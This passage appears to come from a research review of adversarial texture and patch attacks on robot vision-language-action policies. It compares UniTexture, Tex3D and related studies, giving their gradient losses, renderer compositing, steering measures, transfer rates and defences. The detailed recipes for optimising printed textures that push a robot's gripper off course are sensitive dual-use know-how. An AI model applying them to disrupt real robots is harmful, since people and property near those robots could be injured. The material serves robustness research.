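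In another experiment the team digitally swapped objects between two scenes, which reduced a score for reliance on the shortcut from 0.8 to about 0.25 on the real robot. Each of these remedies targets a cue the researchers had already identified. Showing every task from several angles should not reduce a policy's reliance on the print on a plate. Randomising textures would be a closer equivalent for that cue. An attacker might also exploit a background shortcut by making one scene look like another, but Xing and colleagues did not compute any adversarial patterns.

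### Named policies under one change at a time

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies on the LIBERO suites, changing one aspect of the set-up at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the policies and five of the seven kinds of change. "Background" means new textures and materials on the table and in the scene, and "layout" means extra objects or a target in a different place. OpenVLA-OFT is OpenVLA with a later fine-tuning method and an added wrist camera.

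| Policy | No change | Camera position | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
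| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites comes closest to testing the effect of adding tasks. It learned 40 tasks, while the standard version appears to consist of separate copies trained on ten tasks each. The 40-task version did about 6 points better under new lighting and about 9 points worse with new backgrounds. The other differences in the table are 4 points or less. In this comparison, training on four times as many tasks, with four times as many demonstrations, did not generally protect against visual changes. Both versions started from a model already trained on 970,000 episodes, so the result may not apply to a policy with little earlier training.

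Other design choices mattered much more. When the external camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of attempts with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. When Fei and colleagues replaced the external camera's images with black frames, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. The wrist view explains much of these policies' resistance to new lighting. The fine-tuning method also matters. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera share their earlier training and rely on an external view, but they score 4.4% and 68.2% respectively under new lighting. Fei and colleagues attribute the robustness of π0 and π0-FAST to diverse training, yet these two models from the same company differ by 50 points when the camera moves.

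Fei and colleagues found that adding distracting objects only slightly reduced the success rates of five policies, including π0, while moving the target reduced them far more. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on LIBERO-Object with an empty instruction as with the real one. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero and the robot still tended to go for the original target. Xing and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut. The result also weakens the argument that varied instructions protect a policy, since the instruction may have little influence on the movement.

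*LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a second benchmark, attributes standard LIBERO scores above 90% largely to memorisation. It separately tests changes to objects, positions, instruction wording and the task itself. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used 200 episodes for each combination of suite and change, so a success rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points.

Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 scores 84.6% across all seven kinds of change, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. The same study finds a gap of 18.3 points between two policies of similar size and design that differ mainly in how information from the vision-language model reaches the part that generates actions. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world action model, a policy that also predicts how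 the scene will change and uses this prediction to produce actions. It scores 87.8% overall and 94.1% with new backgrounds, without the large-scale robot training that π0.5 received. Training on broad robot data is therefore not the only way to make policies robust to ordinary changes.

None of these studies isolated the effect of the number of tasks. That would require training one policy on ten tasks and another on 100, for example, with the same total number of demonstrations, recorded with the same objects and in the same rooms.

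### Random changes and the worst change

A success rate under random changes averages over the changes the experimenters chose to include. An attacker looks for the most harmful change, which can be too rare to appear in random tests. If a policy succeeds with each of 200 randomly drawn textures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of textures that make it fail is still about 1.5%. There are so many possible textures that even if only one in a million caused failure, an attacker would have a vast number to choose from and could use gradients to search for them.

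A simple calculation shows how much more an adversarial pattern can move a robot than a random one. Suppose a plate covers 50 by 50 pixels in a camera image. With three colour values per pixel, a pattern can change d = 7,500 numbers. Suppose changing any one of them by ε shifts the gripper's commanded height by a tiny amount a, up or down depending on the direction of the change. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of a√d. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every shift is upwards, the total is ad, which is √d ≈ 87 times as large, although no value has changed by more than ε. If a random pattern typically moved the command by 0.1 mm, an adversarial one would move it by almost 9 mm.

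This is the largest advantage possible in a linear model, which holds only for small changes. The advantage shrinks if the command depends mainly on a few pixels. An ordinary change such as dimmer light can also have a stronger effect than independent noise, because it alters many pixels in the same direction. A printed texture is limited further because it must work from many viewpoints. But more trials or a higher average score would not close the gap, since both concern typical changes.

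The choice of test conditions can widen it further. Barreiros and colleagues informally tried many kinds of change before their main trials and avoided those that caused failures from many starting arrangements, because such tests would not have distinguished the policies well. This is sensible for comparing two training methods, but it leaves out the conditions that matter most for a worst-case claim.

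Ordinary tests can still reveal that a policy is fragile even when nobody attacks it. New backgrounds alone cut OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 25.3%. The effect of an attack on such a policy is hard to interpret without a random texture for comparison.

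## Simulation experiments with one texture shared across ten tasks

Dai and colleagues tested whether one fixed pattern can disrupt many of a policy's tasks. Their attack, UniTexture, computes a texture for a plate or a bowl and keeps it the same across all ten tasks of a LIBERO suite. When they attacked OpenVLA and π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal, the average success rate fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. They concluded that task diversity does not inherently protect a VLA model from a shared pattern.

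### How the attack computes one texture for ten tasks

The attacker can change the surface colours of one object, but not its shape, the instructions or the robot's software. The attacker needs white-box access to the policy, because the method sends gradients from the policy's actions back to the texture. They also need images of the tasks to optimise the texture on. The finished texture stays the same whichever task the robot is doing.

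LIBERO's simulator cannot supply these gradients. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which describes another attack with textured objects, explains that standard robot simulators draw pictures with operations that have no usable gradient. Its solution is to let the simulator draw the scene and a second, differentiable renderer draw only the attacked object. UniTexture also draws the object separately and pastes it into the simulator's picture. In its basic form, such a composite is

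I′ = m ⊙ R(θ) + (1 − m) ⊙ I,

where I is the simulator's picture, θ is the list of surface colours, and R(θ) is the second renderer's picture of the object. The mask m is 1 in pixels where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If the gripper hides half of the plate, the mask is 0 there and the policy sees the gripper. Only R(θ) depends on the colours, so the gradient reaches the texture through the visible pixels alone.

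The two renderers have to match closely, because a plate that is slightly too bright or a few pixels out of place could disturb the policy whatever its texture. Dai and colleagues therefore calibrated the differentiable renderer and then froze its settings, so that the optimisation could change only the texture.

The attack searches for the colours that minimise an average loss,

E over k, s, c of L(π(I′(θ, s, c), ℓₖ)),

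where k is the task, ℓₖ its instruction, s the state of the robot and the objects, c the viewpoint, and π the policy. This is expectation over transformation, the averaging method behind the printed turtle, with tasks and instructions added to the things that vary. Each update follows the average of the tasks' gradients, as in the averaging argument for image networks.

The loss L is small when the policy's action is close to one the attacker chose, in most of the experiments an upward movement. For OpenVLA, the attack works on the action tokens. A standard targeted loss for tokens is

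−log P(z\* | I′, ℓ, earlier tokens),

where z\* is the token for the desired vertical movement. For π0.5, the attack works on flow matching. If A\* is a block of actions with the desired movement and ε is the starting noise, the corresponding loss is

‖v − (A\* − ε)‖²,

where v is the direction the network predicts. The token loss concerns one symbol, the third of the seven that OpenVLA outputs at each step. The flow-matching loss acts on a whole block of continuous actions.

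### Measures of failure and of steering

Dai and colleagues ran 100 episodes, ten per task, for each combination of policy, suite and object. OpenVLA processed a new image after every action and π0.5 after every five.

A fall in the success rate does not show that the attacker controls the robot's movement. To measure control, the team computed two predictions at every query from the same simulator state, one with the clean image and one with the textured object. For π0.5 both predictions also started from the same noise. The robot executed only the prediction from the attacked image. The target direction shift (TDS) is the average difference over the T steps of an episode,

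TDS = (100/T) × Σ σ(a_adv − a_clean),

where a_adv and a_clean are the two commands in the targeted dimension and σ is +1 or −1, depending on the direction the attacker wants. If the commands run from −1 to 1, a TDS of 10 means an average shift of 0.1. The paired direction hit rate is the percentage of steps on which the shift in the desired direction is at least 0.01.

| Policy | Suite | Object | Success without attack (%) | Success with UniTexture (%) | TDS with UniTexture | Hit rate with noise texture (%) | Hit rate with UniTexture (%) |
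|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | plate | 84 | 53 | 3.0 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | bowl | 84 | 25 | −2.4 | 30.3 | 33.3 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | plate | 80 | 58 | 1.9 | 27.6 | 33.8 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | bowl | 80 | 29 | 2.5 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | plate | 99 | 33 | 10.6 | 44.0 | 61.0 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | bowl | 99 | 40 | 17.9 | 42.6 | 65.5 |
| π0.5 | Goal | plate | 97 | 77 | 6.6 | 31.7 | 49.3 |
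| π0.5 | Goal | bowl | 97 | 72 | 4.9 | 29.6 | 44.7 |

The clean results for OpenVLA agree with the published scores listed in *Focusing on What Matters* (2025), which are 84.7% on Spatial and 79.2% on Goal. Those scores come from many more episodes, 1,500 per suite in *OpenVLA*. The smallest drop in the table, from 97% to 77%, has a 95% interval of about ±9 points if the episodes are independent.

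### What the controls isolate

The four clean success rates average (84 + 80 + 99 + 97)/4 = 90.0%, and the eight under attack average 387/8 = 48.4%. Two controls split this drop of about 42 points into steps.

In one control, the object kept its original texture, but the team drew it with the second renderer and pasted it in, as in the attack. Success averaged 87.8%, so redrawing the object lowered success by about 2 points. The other control replaced the original texture with random noise, sampled once and then kept fixed. Success averaged 81.1%, so an unfamiliar but arbitrary surface lowered it by about 7 points more. The optimised texture lowered success by a further 33 points, nearly four fifths of the total fall.

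The averages obscure a large difference between the policies. For the bowl on Spatial, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 84% to 77% with the redrawn original, 53% with noise and 25% with the optimised texture. The corresponding rates for π0.5 were 99%, 99%, 98% and 40%. Noise barely affected π0.5 here but caused about two fifths of OpenVLA's total loss. This one OpenVLA setting accounts for 3 of the 7 points by which noise lowered the average success rate.

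Random noise is also a rather lenient control. Fine speckle partly blurs into grey at a distance from the camera, whereas an optimised texture can have larger patches of colour that remain visible. A single noise pattern also cannot represent all arbitrary textures. A stricter control would have the same colours and patch sizes as the adversarial texture but would not be computed for the policy under test.

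The same renderer supplied the gradients and drew the object during the test episodes, which gave the attacker an advantage that the controls do not remove. The optimisation could exploit small peculiarities of that renderer, so the results don't show how well the texture would work if the simulator itself drew the object.

### The direction of the push

On Spatial, the textures steered π0.5 as intended. The bowl texture raised the vertical command by 0.179 on average and had a hit rate of 65.5%. For comparison, a texture that changed the command at random, up as often as down, could reach nearly 50%. All four of OpenVLA's hit rates were below 38%, only 3 to 10 points above those with noise.

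The shift is relative to what the policy would have done from the same position without the texture. If the texture has already lifted the gripper too high, the clean prediction may be a downward correction, and a command to stay still would then count as an upward shift. In one π0.5 episode with a TDS of 18.3, the gripper alternated between upward movements and downward corrections, rather than steadily rising, until the episode failed. Without the attack, the average command in that task was downward.

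Dai and colleagues broke down the results for π0.5 on Spatial by task. Both textures shifted the command upwards on all ten tasks, with hit rates between 42% and 90%, and the robot failed at least once in ten attempts for each of the 20 combinations of task and object. At the clean success rate of 99%, about one in ten sets of ten attempts would include a failure, so a single failure is weak evidence for any one task, but chance cannot explain failures in all 20 combinations. The strength of the effect varied widely between tasks. With the plate texture, the robot failed every attempt at two tasks and succeeded in 33 of 80 attempts (41%) at the other eight.

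The target direction strongly affects the results. The next table gives the results for π0.5 on Spatial after the team recomputed the plate texture for each of six targets.

| Target movement | Success (%) | TDS | Hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 33 | 10.6 | 61.0 |
| Down | 91 | 2.7 | 36.4 |
| Towards the camera | 62 | 4.8 | 48.1 |
| Away from the camera | 38 | 5.6 | 55.3 |
| Left in the camera view | 68 | 3.8 | 50.8 |
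| Right in the camera view | 45 | 4.3 | 55.1 |

Dai and colleagues explain the difference between 33% and 91% by saying that an upward push keeps the gripper away from the objects it has to touch, while a downward push often matches the movement the robot is about to make. The downward texture also shifted the command much less, so the two textures differ in strength as well as direction. The mean success rate over the six targets is 56%, so the upward target used in the other experiments is a favourable choice for the attacker. A real attacker could make the same choice if they only wanted the robot to fail. The method would be much less useful to someone who wanted the gripper to press down on an object, at least on these tasks.

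### Reuse on the other suite and the other policy

Dai and colleagues then reused the textures without further optimisation. The table compares success rates with textures computed for the tested policy and suite, for the tested policy on the other suite, and for the other policy on the tested suite.

| Policy and suite tested | Object | Same policy and suite (%) | Other suite (%) | Other policy (%) |
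|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | plate | 53 | 72 | 61 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | bowl | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | plate | 58 | 65 | 55 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | bowl | 29 | 39 | 41 |
| π0.5, Spatial | plate | 33 | 78 | 92 |
| π0.5, Spatial | bowl | 40 | 53 | 95 |
| π0.5, Goal | plate | 77 | 74 | 94 |
| π0.5, Goal | bowl | 72 | 81 | 97 |

Textures from the other suite reduced success below the noise control in all eight cases. For OpenVLA, the textures also transferred to another network, because each suite has its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

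Transfer between the two policies was very uneven. π0.5 had an average success rate of 94.5% with textures computed for OpenVLA, compared with 55.5% with textures computed for π0.5. The transferred textures come close to the stricter control described above, since the same method produced them but did not optimise them for π0.5. The gap of 39 percentage points is good evidence that π0.5 fails because of the particular pattern and not because the plate or bowl looks strange.

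The same comparison had a different result for OpenVLA, whose average success rate was 41% with textures computed for it and 46% with those computed for π0.5. Access to OpenVLA's gradients therefore gave the attacker little additional advantage. Either the π0.5 textures exploit features that both networks share, or OpenVLA fails with a wide range of strongly patterned objects.

Dai and colleagues favour the view that OpenVLA is fragile to changes in appearance. With the bowl on Spatial, OpenVLA's success rate was almost the same for its own texture (25%), the texture computed on Goal (24%) and the texture from π0.5 (26%). All three had hit rates close to the noise control's, and in each case the policy failed without moving consistently upwards. This agrees with OpenVLA's low scores under the ordinary changes in LIBERO-Plus, which average 15.6% according to *Libra-VLA* (2026).

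They offer a second explanation based on the action tokens. If the texture changes the token for vertical movement, OpenVLA generates the later rotation and gripper tokens based on that wrong token, so the whole action can go wrong without a steady push upwards. This could explain why textures computed against OpenVLA disrupt it without steering it. But textures computed against π0.5 did about as much damage, although the attacker never used OpenVLA's token loss to compute them. Fragility to appearance explains both results more simply, although wrong tokens may still spread the error in either case.

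A policy that fails when a bowl looks unfamiliar will fail on every task with that bowl, so an attacker hardly needs to find a pattern that works on all ten. π0.5 is unaffected by the noise texture but fails with the optimised one, so its results are stronger evidence that different tasks share a weakness to a specific pattern.

### What the results imply about task diversity

One texture disrupted all ten Spatial tasks, so performing many tasks does not make a policy immune to a shared pattern. Dai and colleagues did not attack a matched policy trained on a single task, so their results do not show whether multitask training makes a policy harder to attack. If such a policy had fallen from 99% to 10% under an equally strong attack, the 33% for π0.5 would count as substantial protection. They also did not compare the shared texture with ten textures computed for one task each, which would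 show how much weaker the attack becomes when one texture has to work on every task.

The ten tasks are also similar to one another. Every Spatial task is to put a bowl on a plate, so the robot makes nearly the same movement each time from a different starting point. An upward push interferes with both the grasp and the placement. The tasks' gradients therefore probably don't conflict much.

Goal is a better test, because Liu and colleagues designed it to vary motions and behaviours. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists its ten instructions, which include opening a drawer, turning on the stove and pushing the plate, though seven still consist of putting one object on or in another. On Goal, π0.5 kept a success rate of 72% to 77%, compared with 33% to 40% on Spatial, which would fit the idea that varied tasks offer some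 protection. The pattern is much weaker for OpenVLA. With the plate texture, it lost 37% of its clean successes on Spatial and 28% on Goal. With the bowl texture, it lost 70% on Spatial and 64% on Goal.

The shift measurements help to narrow down the cause. Dai and colleagues tested π0.5 with an upward target in twelve combinations of texture and suite, counting the transfer tests. In the nine with a TDS of 6.6 or less, the success rate was between 72% and 97%. In the three with a TDS above 10, it was between 33% and 53%. The plate texture computed on Goal had a TDS of 6.6 on both suites, and π0.5 succeeded in 77% of attempts on Goal and 78% on Spatial. The Goal tasks therefore do not seem to tolerate a given push better. The textures simply push less there. (The measure is not fully independent of the outcome, since failed episodes usually last longer and contribute more steps.)

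Conflicting gradients between the tasks could explain the weaker effect, in which case task diversity would really protect the policy. But the patterned object may also matter less in Goal. The robot has to use the plate in all ten Spatial tasks but in only two Goal tasks, and the bowl in five Goal tasks. In the other Goal tasks, the patterned object stands unused on the table. A plate texture that made the two plate tasks fail without affecting the other eight would lower the success rate by about 20 points, which matches the drop for π0.5. The published breakdown by task covers only Spatial, so this explanation can't be ruled out. Measuring each task's gradient for the plate would separate the two explanations, since an unimportant object gives small gradients and conflicting tasks give large ones that point in different directions.

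A second attack study, *DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of the object's role. The researchers used an image-generation model to propose natural-looking textures, for example for a tablecloth, and searched for those that made full episodes fail. They placed the texture in the same upper-left region of the image in every suite. They measured the share of episodes that the policy completes with a plain surface but fails with the texture. They tested each policy on 30 episodes per suite, three per task.

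| Policy | Object (%) | Spatial (%) | Goal (%) | Long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 69.2 | 33.3 | 20.7 | 59.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 59.3 | 63.6 | 57.7 |

Goal is again the suite on which π0.5 loses least. It loses 6 of 29 episodes there and 9 of 27 on Spatial, a difference that chance could explain. However, the Goal episodes were harder to disrupt whichever suite the texture came from. Xia and colleagues tried textures selected on each of the four suites, and all of them did less damage on Goal (14.8% to 29.6%) than on Spatial (38.1% to 52.4%). On the other suites, the texture selected on Goal did about as well as the textures selected there. It reached 40.7% against 44.4% on Object, 42.9% against 42.9% on Spatial, and 45.8% against 33.3% on Long. In this attack, then, searching on varied tasks did not make the texture less effective.

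Variety alone does not explain the ranking of the suites. The Long suite combines different scenes, objects and goals, yet π0.5 lost 59.3% of its successes there, perhaps because longer tasks give the policy more chances to fail. OpenVLA-OFT also did no better on Goal than on Spatial.

The instruction may have more influence on Goal than on the other suites. All ten Goal tasks start from the same layout, so only the text tells the policy which movement is right. Both policies lost the most on LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT works almost as well with an empty instruction. A policy that follows the text more closely may depend less on details of the image. But the fixed layout also lets a policy memorise object positions, and *RageVLA* (2026) argues that strong LIBERO models have learned to replay trajectories from training. A robot replaying a memorised movement may ignore an adversarial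 plate but also miss a bowl that someone has moved. If this is why π0.5 did well on Goal, the protection would probably shrink in a kitchen where objects change places.

UniTexture's set-up favours the attacker in several ways. The plate or bowl is present in every task, and the attacker optimises the texture using the policy's parameters, on the same suite they later attack. The experiments took place only in simulation, and neither policy had a defence, such as training with randomly coloured objects. On the other hand, Dai and colleagues computed each texture for a fixed target direction. An attacker who instead optimised for failure over whole episodes might find stronger textures, including on Goal.

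## Attack experiments fitted to a single task

An attacker who wants to disrupt only one task can compute a pattern for that task alone, rather than one that must work across ten. If such patterns cause many more failures than the shared textures of Dai and colleagues, then each task gets some protection from the attacker's need to cover the other nine. Researchers have run single-task attacks both on VLA models that can do many tasks and on small policies trained on only one.

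### Tex3D: a separate texture for each task

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, attacked OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 on the four LIBERO suites by recolouring an object that the robot handles. Their objective covers one instruction and one task's sequence of images, and Dai and colleagues describe the method as computing a separate texture for each task. The untargeted version searches for the colours that maximise

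Σₜ wₜ × (average over viewpoints m of ‖π(I′ₜₘ, ℓ) − aₜₘ‖),

where I′ₜₘ is the image at step t with the textured object, ℓ is the instruction, aₜₘ is the policy's action for the same view with the normal object, and wₜ is the weight of that step.

As in UniTexture, one renderer draws the scene and a differentiable one draws the object. Chen and colleagues copy the object's pose, the camera position and the lighting from the simulator to the differentiable renderer, rather than calibrating it on example images, and they put each updated texture back on the object in the simulator. OpenVLA failed in 88.1% of attempts with everything aligned, 76.8% without lighting alignment, and 65.8% without pose and camera alignment. Drawing the whole scene in the differentiable renderer caused slightly fewer failures (84.6%) and took about 25 seconds per update instead of seven.

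The weights wₜ concentrate the attack on moments when the scene changes quickly, such as the grasp. An image encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers fₜ. The speed of change is vₜ = ‖fₜ₊₁ − fₜ₋₁‖/2, and the change in speed is |vₜ − vₜ₋₁|. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 over the episode, the method takes the larger as the score sₜ and sets

wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ),

where the sum runs over all frames and a smaller τ concentrates the weight more. If τ were 0.35, a frame with a score of 0.9 would count about 7.4 times as much as one with a score of 0.2. In a sample episode, Chen and colleagues list weights of 0.90 for the grasp, 0.37 for reaching and 0.20 for the start. (Their five listed values add up to 1.99, so they must be on a different scale from wₜ, which adds up to 1.) With equal weights, OpenVLA's failure rate was 82.1%, so the weighting adds 6 points.

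The last component stores the object's colours at the corners, or vertices, of the triangles that make up its surface. The method optimises one colour per vertex and blends the colours in between. This requires optimising far fewer numbers than a full texture map does and produces smoother patterns, which Chen and colleagues expected to be less specific to the attacked model. With the same frame weighting, replacing a full map with vertex colours raised the failure rate from 82.9% to 88.1% on OpenVLA and from 58.3% to 69.3% on π0.5.

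The table gives mean failure rates in percent over the four suites, with 50 attempts per task.

| Policy | No attack | Random noise | Texture computed from one frame | Tex3D, untargeted | Tex3D, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1 | 31.1 | 69.0 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 6.5 | 63.5 | 76.0 | 79.3 |
| π0 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 52.6 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| π0.5 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 45.4 | 69.3 | 71.2 |

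The targeted attack steers the gripper towards a different place. Its failure rates count failures at the user's task, so they don't show how often the gripper reached that place. The attacked actions differed from the attacker's intended actions by 0.018 on average for OpenVLA and 0.037 for π0.5, but without the same measurement for an unattacked policy, it is hard to tell how much of this closeness the texture caused.

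### Controls, transfer and image filters

Chen and colleagues also recoloured the objects plain green, red, yellow or blue. On the Spatial suite, these colours raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 15.6% to at most 24.4%, random noise raised it to 24.6%, and the fitted textures raised it to 95.8%. Drawing the normal object with the second renderer added at most 1.2 percentage points to the failure rate on any suite.

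In these controls, OpenVLA mostly tolerates a bowl in a new colour, so its weakness seems to concern strong patterns rather than any unfamiliar appearance. The noise bowl of Dai and colleagues had a higher failure rate, 47% on the same suite, probably because they replaced the whole surface with noise. Chen and colleagues say they perturbed the texture with noise, which may leave more of the original colours visible.

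Textures transferred well between related models. Those computed for OpenVLA made OpenVLA-OFT fail in 67% of attempts on average, and those computed for π0 made π0.5 fail in 55%. The effect was weaker between model families. Textures computed for OpenVLA made π0.5 fail in 32% of attempts, less than half the rate with textures computed for π0.5 itself. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues, π0.5 failed in only 5.5% of attempts with textures computed for OpenVLA. The smoother vertex colours may explain part of the difference.

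Chen and colleagues tried four simple image filters (JPEG compression, added noise, a median blur and a reduction in colour levels), but OpenVLA's failure rate stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%, about a point below its rate without a filter. Such filters remove fine detail, but the blended vertex colours form larger areas that survive them. The attackers had also included random blur and brightness changes in the optimisation. Covering parts of the image may work better, as Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) later found in *CertVLA*.

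### Printed objects on a Franka arm

For the physical trials, Chen and colleagues 3D-printed objects with and without the adversarial colours and used a Franka arm with a single camera to pick and place them. They ran 100 attempts per task and shifted the objects' positions. The robot failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of attempts with the textured objects. With a flat patch computed by the method of Wang and colleagues, it failed in 40.8% to 50.8% of attempts, and in 49.8% to 56.6% when they optimised the patch using random transformations.

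The comparison and the simulations both support using textures rather than patches when the geometry varies. In simulation, the patch caused failure in every attempt under the original conditions, but in only 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object rotated. The texture's failure rate stayed between 80.8% and 88.1%. An attacker who knows exactly where the camera will be would therefore do better with the patch. The main text gives no failure rate for the plain printed objects, so the physical trials do not show how much of the 67% failure rate the colours caused.

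A pattern fitted to one task can work with more than one arrangement of objects. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked three VLA models that produce an intermediate plan, such as a subtask or a path, before they act. For each task, they computed one flat patch from 25 arrangements. The patch made the robot do what the attacker had chosen, such as picking up a different object, in 52.5% of attempts with those arrangements and 51.6% with ten new ones. Rewording the instruction had a larger effect on one model, InstructVLA, where the attack's success fell from 67.4% to 25.1%, but barely changed the success rate on another, MolmoAct.

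### A wrist camera and a policy with one task

*Beyond the Patch* attacks a policy that has a single task and takes no instruction. The policy is a small network trained by reinforcement learning to move a gripper to a can of tomato soup, using only a wrist camera. The adversarial object is a mustard bottle elsewhere in the scene. As the gripper moves, the bottle changes size in the image and can drop out of view, after which its texture has no effect.

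The attack therefore pulls the gripper towards the bottle, which keeps it in view. For each action, the loss is

1 − cos(angle between the gripper's heading and the direction to the bottle) + 0.1 × (distance to the bottle).

With this loss and the additions below, the robot failed to reach the can in 81.8% of episodes and went to the bottle in 80.4%. With a loss that pushed the action away from the correct one in any direction, the robot failed in only 15.2%, because the policy recovered once the bottle was out of sight. The attacker collects training images from ten-step runs with the current texture, so the optimisation includes positions that the attack causes.

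Only large patches of colour can be distinguished from far away, while fine detail matters close up, so the optimisation starts with distant views and moves to near ones in five stages. With this order, the gripper went to the bottle in 80.4% of episodes. The rate was 73.7% when the distances were mixed throughout and 67.0% in the reverse order, where the later optimisation for distant views blurred the fine detail.

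The attack also uses a saliency map, a gradient-based estimate of how much each image region influences the action. An extra loss raises the average saliency on the bottle and lowers it on the can. Adding this loss increased the share of episodes that ended at the bottle only slightly, from 78.1% to 80.4%.

The team compared the bottle with a flat patch optimised in the same way. When the camera looked almost straight down, the patch attracted the gripper in 73% of episodes and the bottle in 78%. At angles of 70 to 90 degrees from the vertical, the patch attracted it in 10.6% and the bottle in 34.2%. Unlike Dai and colleagues, the team tested the textures in the simulator's own renderer.

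On a physical Fetch robot, textured cubes and cylinders caused failure in 60% to 77% of attempts and attracted the gripper in 50% to 73%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so its 95% interval extends about 15 to 18 points either way. Changing light from a monitor reduced the attraction rate to between 33% and 37%. The robot only had to come within ten centimetres of a target, and the published results include no plain cube or cylinder for comparison.

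### Five ways of learning from demonstrations

Patil, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *How vulnerable is my policy?*, attacked policies trained with five behaviour-cloning algorithms, which teach a policy to copy demonstrated actions. Each policy learned one simulated task. Vanilla BC predicts an action directly. LSTM-GMM adds memory and predicts a mixture of possible actions, and VQ-BeT chooses from learned action codes. Implicit BC searches for the action its network gives the lowest "energy", and Diffusion Policy refines random noise into actions.

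The attacks change the camera image slightly and use no adversarial object. One computes new noise for every image, and the other adds a single universal perturbation to every image of the task. The table gives success rates in percent on Lift, where the robot raises a cube, and Push-T, where it pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. "Borrowed" means a universal perturbation computed for one of the other four algorithms.

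| Algorithm | Lift, per-image noise | Lift, own universal | Lift, borrowed | Push-T, per-image noise | Push-T, own universal | Push-T, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 48 | 0 | 82 to 100 | 8 | 10 | 14 to 27 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0 | 0 | 0 to 50 | 0 | 9 | 8 to 14 |
| Implicit BC | 21 | 64 | 72 to 84 | 38 | 14 | 24 to 47 |
| Diffusion Policy | 25 | 0 | 100 | 23 | 14 | 61 to 80 |
| VQ-BeT | 8 | 0 | 94 to 98 | 10 | 8 | 17 to 31 |

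No algorithm was robust in every test, but Patil and colleagues conclude that Diffusion Policy is the most robust of the five. The table supports this for perturbations made against other policies, but an attacker with access to Diffusion Policy's gradients reduced its success on Lift to zero. When each algorithm faced a universal perturbation made against it, Implicit BC was the most resistant on Lift. It also best resisted per-image noise on Push-T.

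On Lift, the universal perturbation harmed three of the five policies more than per-image noise did. This is surprising because an attacker who can choose new noise for every image could also use the same noise each time. The per-image attack maximises only the error of the current action, so the action errors it causes may point in different directions and partly cancel, while those caused by a fixed perturbation are more likely to add up.

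Patil and colleagues also added the perturbation computed on Lift to the images of policies trained on two harder tasks. On Can, where the robot moves a can between bins, it reduced success by 40% to 50% for three of the algorithms and had no effect on VQ-BeT. On Square, where the robot fits a nut over a rod, it reduced success by 39% for LSTM-GMM and by at most 11% for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, while Vanilla BC improved. Implicit BC almost never succeeded at either task even without an attack. Perturbations computed for the tested task reduced success by 100%, so a perturbation fitted to one task lost at least half its effect on another. However, each task had its own network, and tasks that share one network may have more weaknesses in common.

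Patil and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, a defence that averages the policy's actions over several noisy copies of the image. Against per-image noise attacks, it raised Diffusion Policy's success from 25% to 98% on Lift, but only from 23% to 24% on Push-T. They suggest that smoothing helps little on Push-T because the block can be pushed in several good ways, and averaging two good movements may produce a bad one.

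### Fitted and shared textures on the same policies

Tex3D and UniTexture both test OpenVLA and π0.5 on Spatial and Goal, and the failure rates they report without an attack differ by less than four percentage points. The table compares failure rates in percent, using Tex3D's untargeted attack.

| Policy and suite | Fitted to each task (Tex3D) | Shared plate texture | Shared bowl texture |
|---|---|---|---|
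| OpenVLA, Spatial | 95.8 | 47 | 75 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 84.8 | 42 | 71 |
| π0.5, Spatial | 71.8 | 67 | 60 |
| π0.5, Goal | 69.7 | 23 | 28 |

On average, OpenVLA failed in 90% of attempts with textures fitted to a single task and 59% with textures shared across tasks. For π0.5, the figures are 71% and 45%. These results are consistent with a texture being less effective when it has to work on many tasks, but the breakdown by suite suggests other causes.

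For π0.5, nearly all of the difference between shared and fitted textures comes from Goal. On Spatial, where every task uses both the plate and the bowl, the shared textures averaged 63.5%, only 8 points below the fitted ones. Goal tasks often don't use the plate or bowl that carries the shared texture, whereas the object given a fitted texture apparently changed with the task. Chen and colleagues' project page shows Goal attacks on tasks with the plate, the bowl and the cream cheese.

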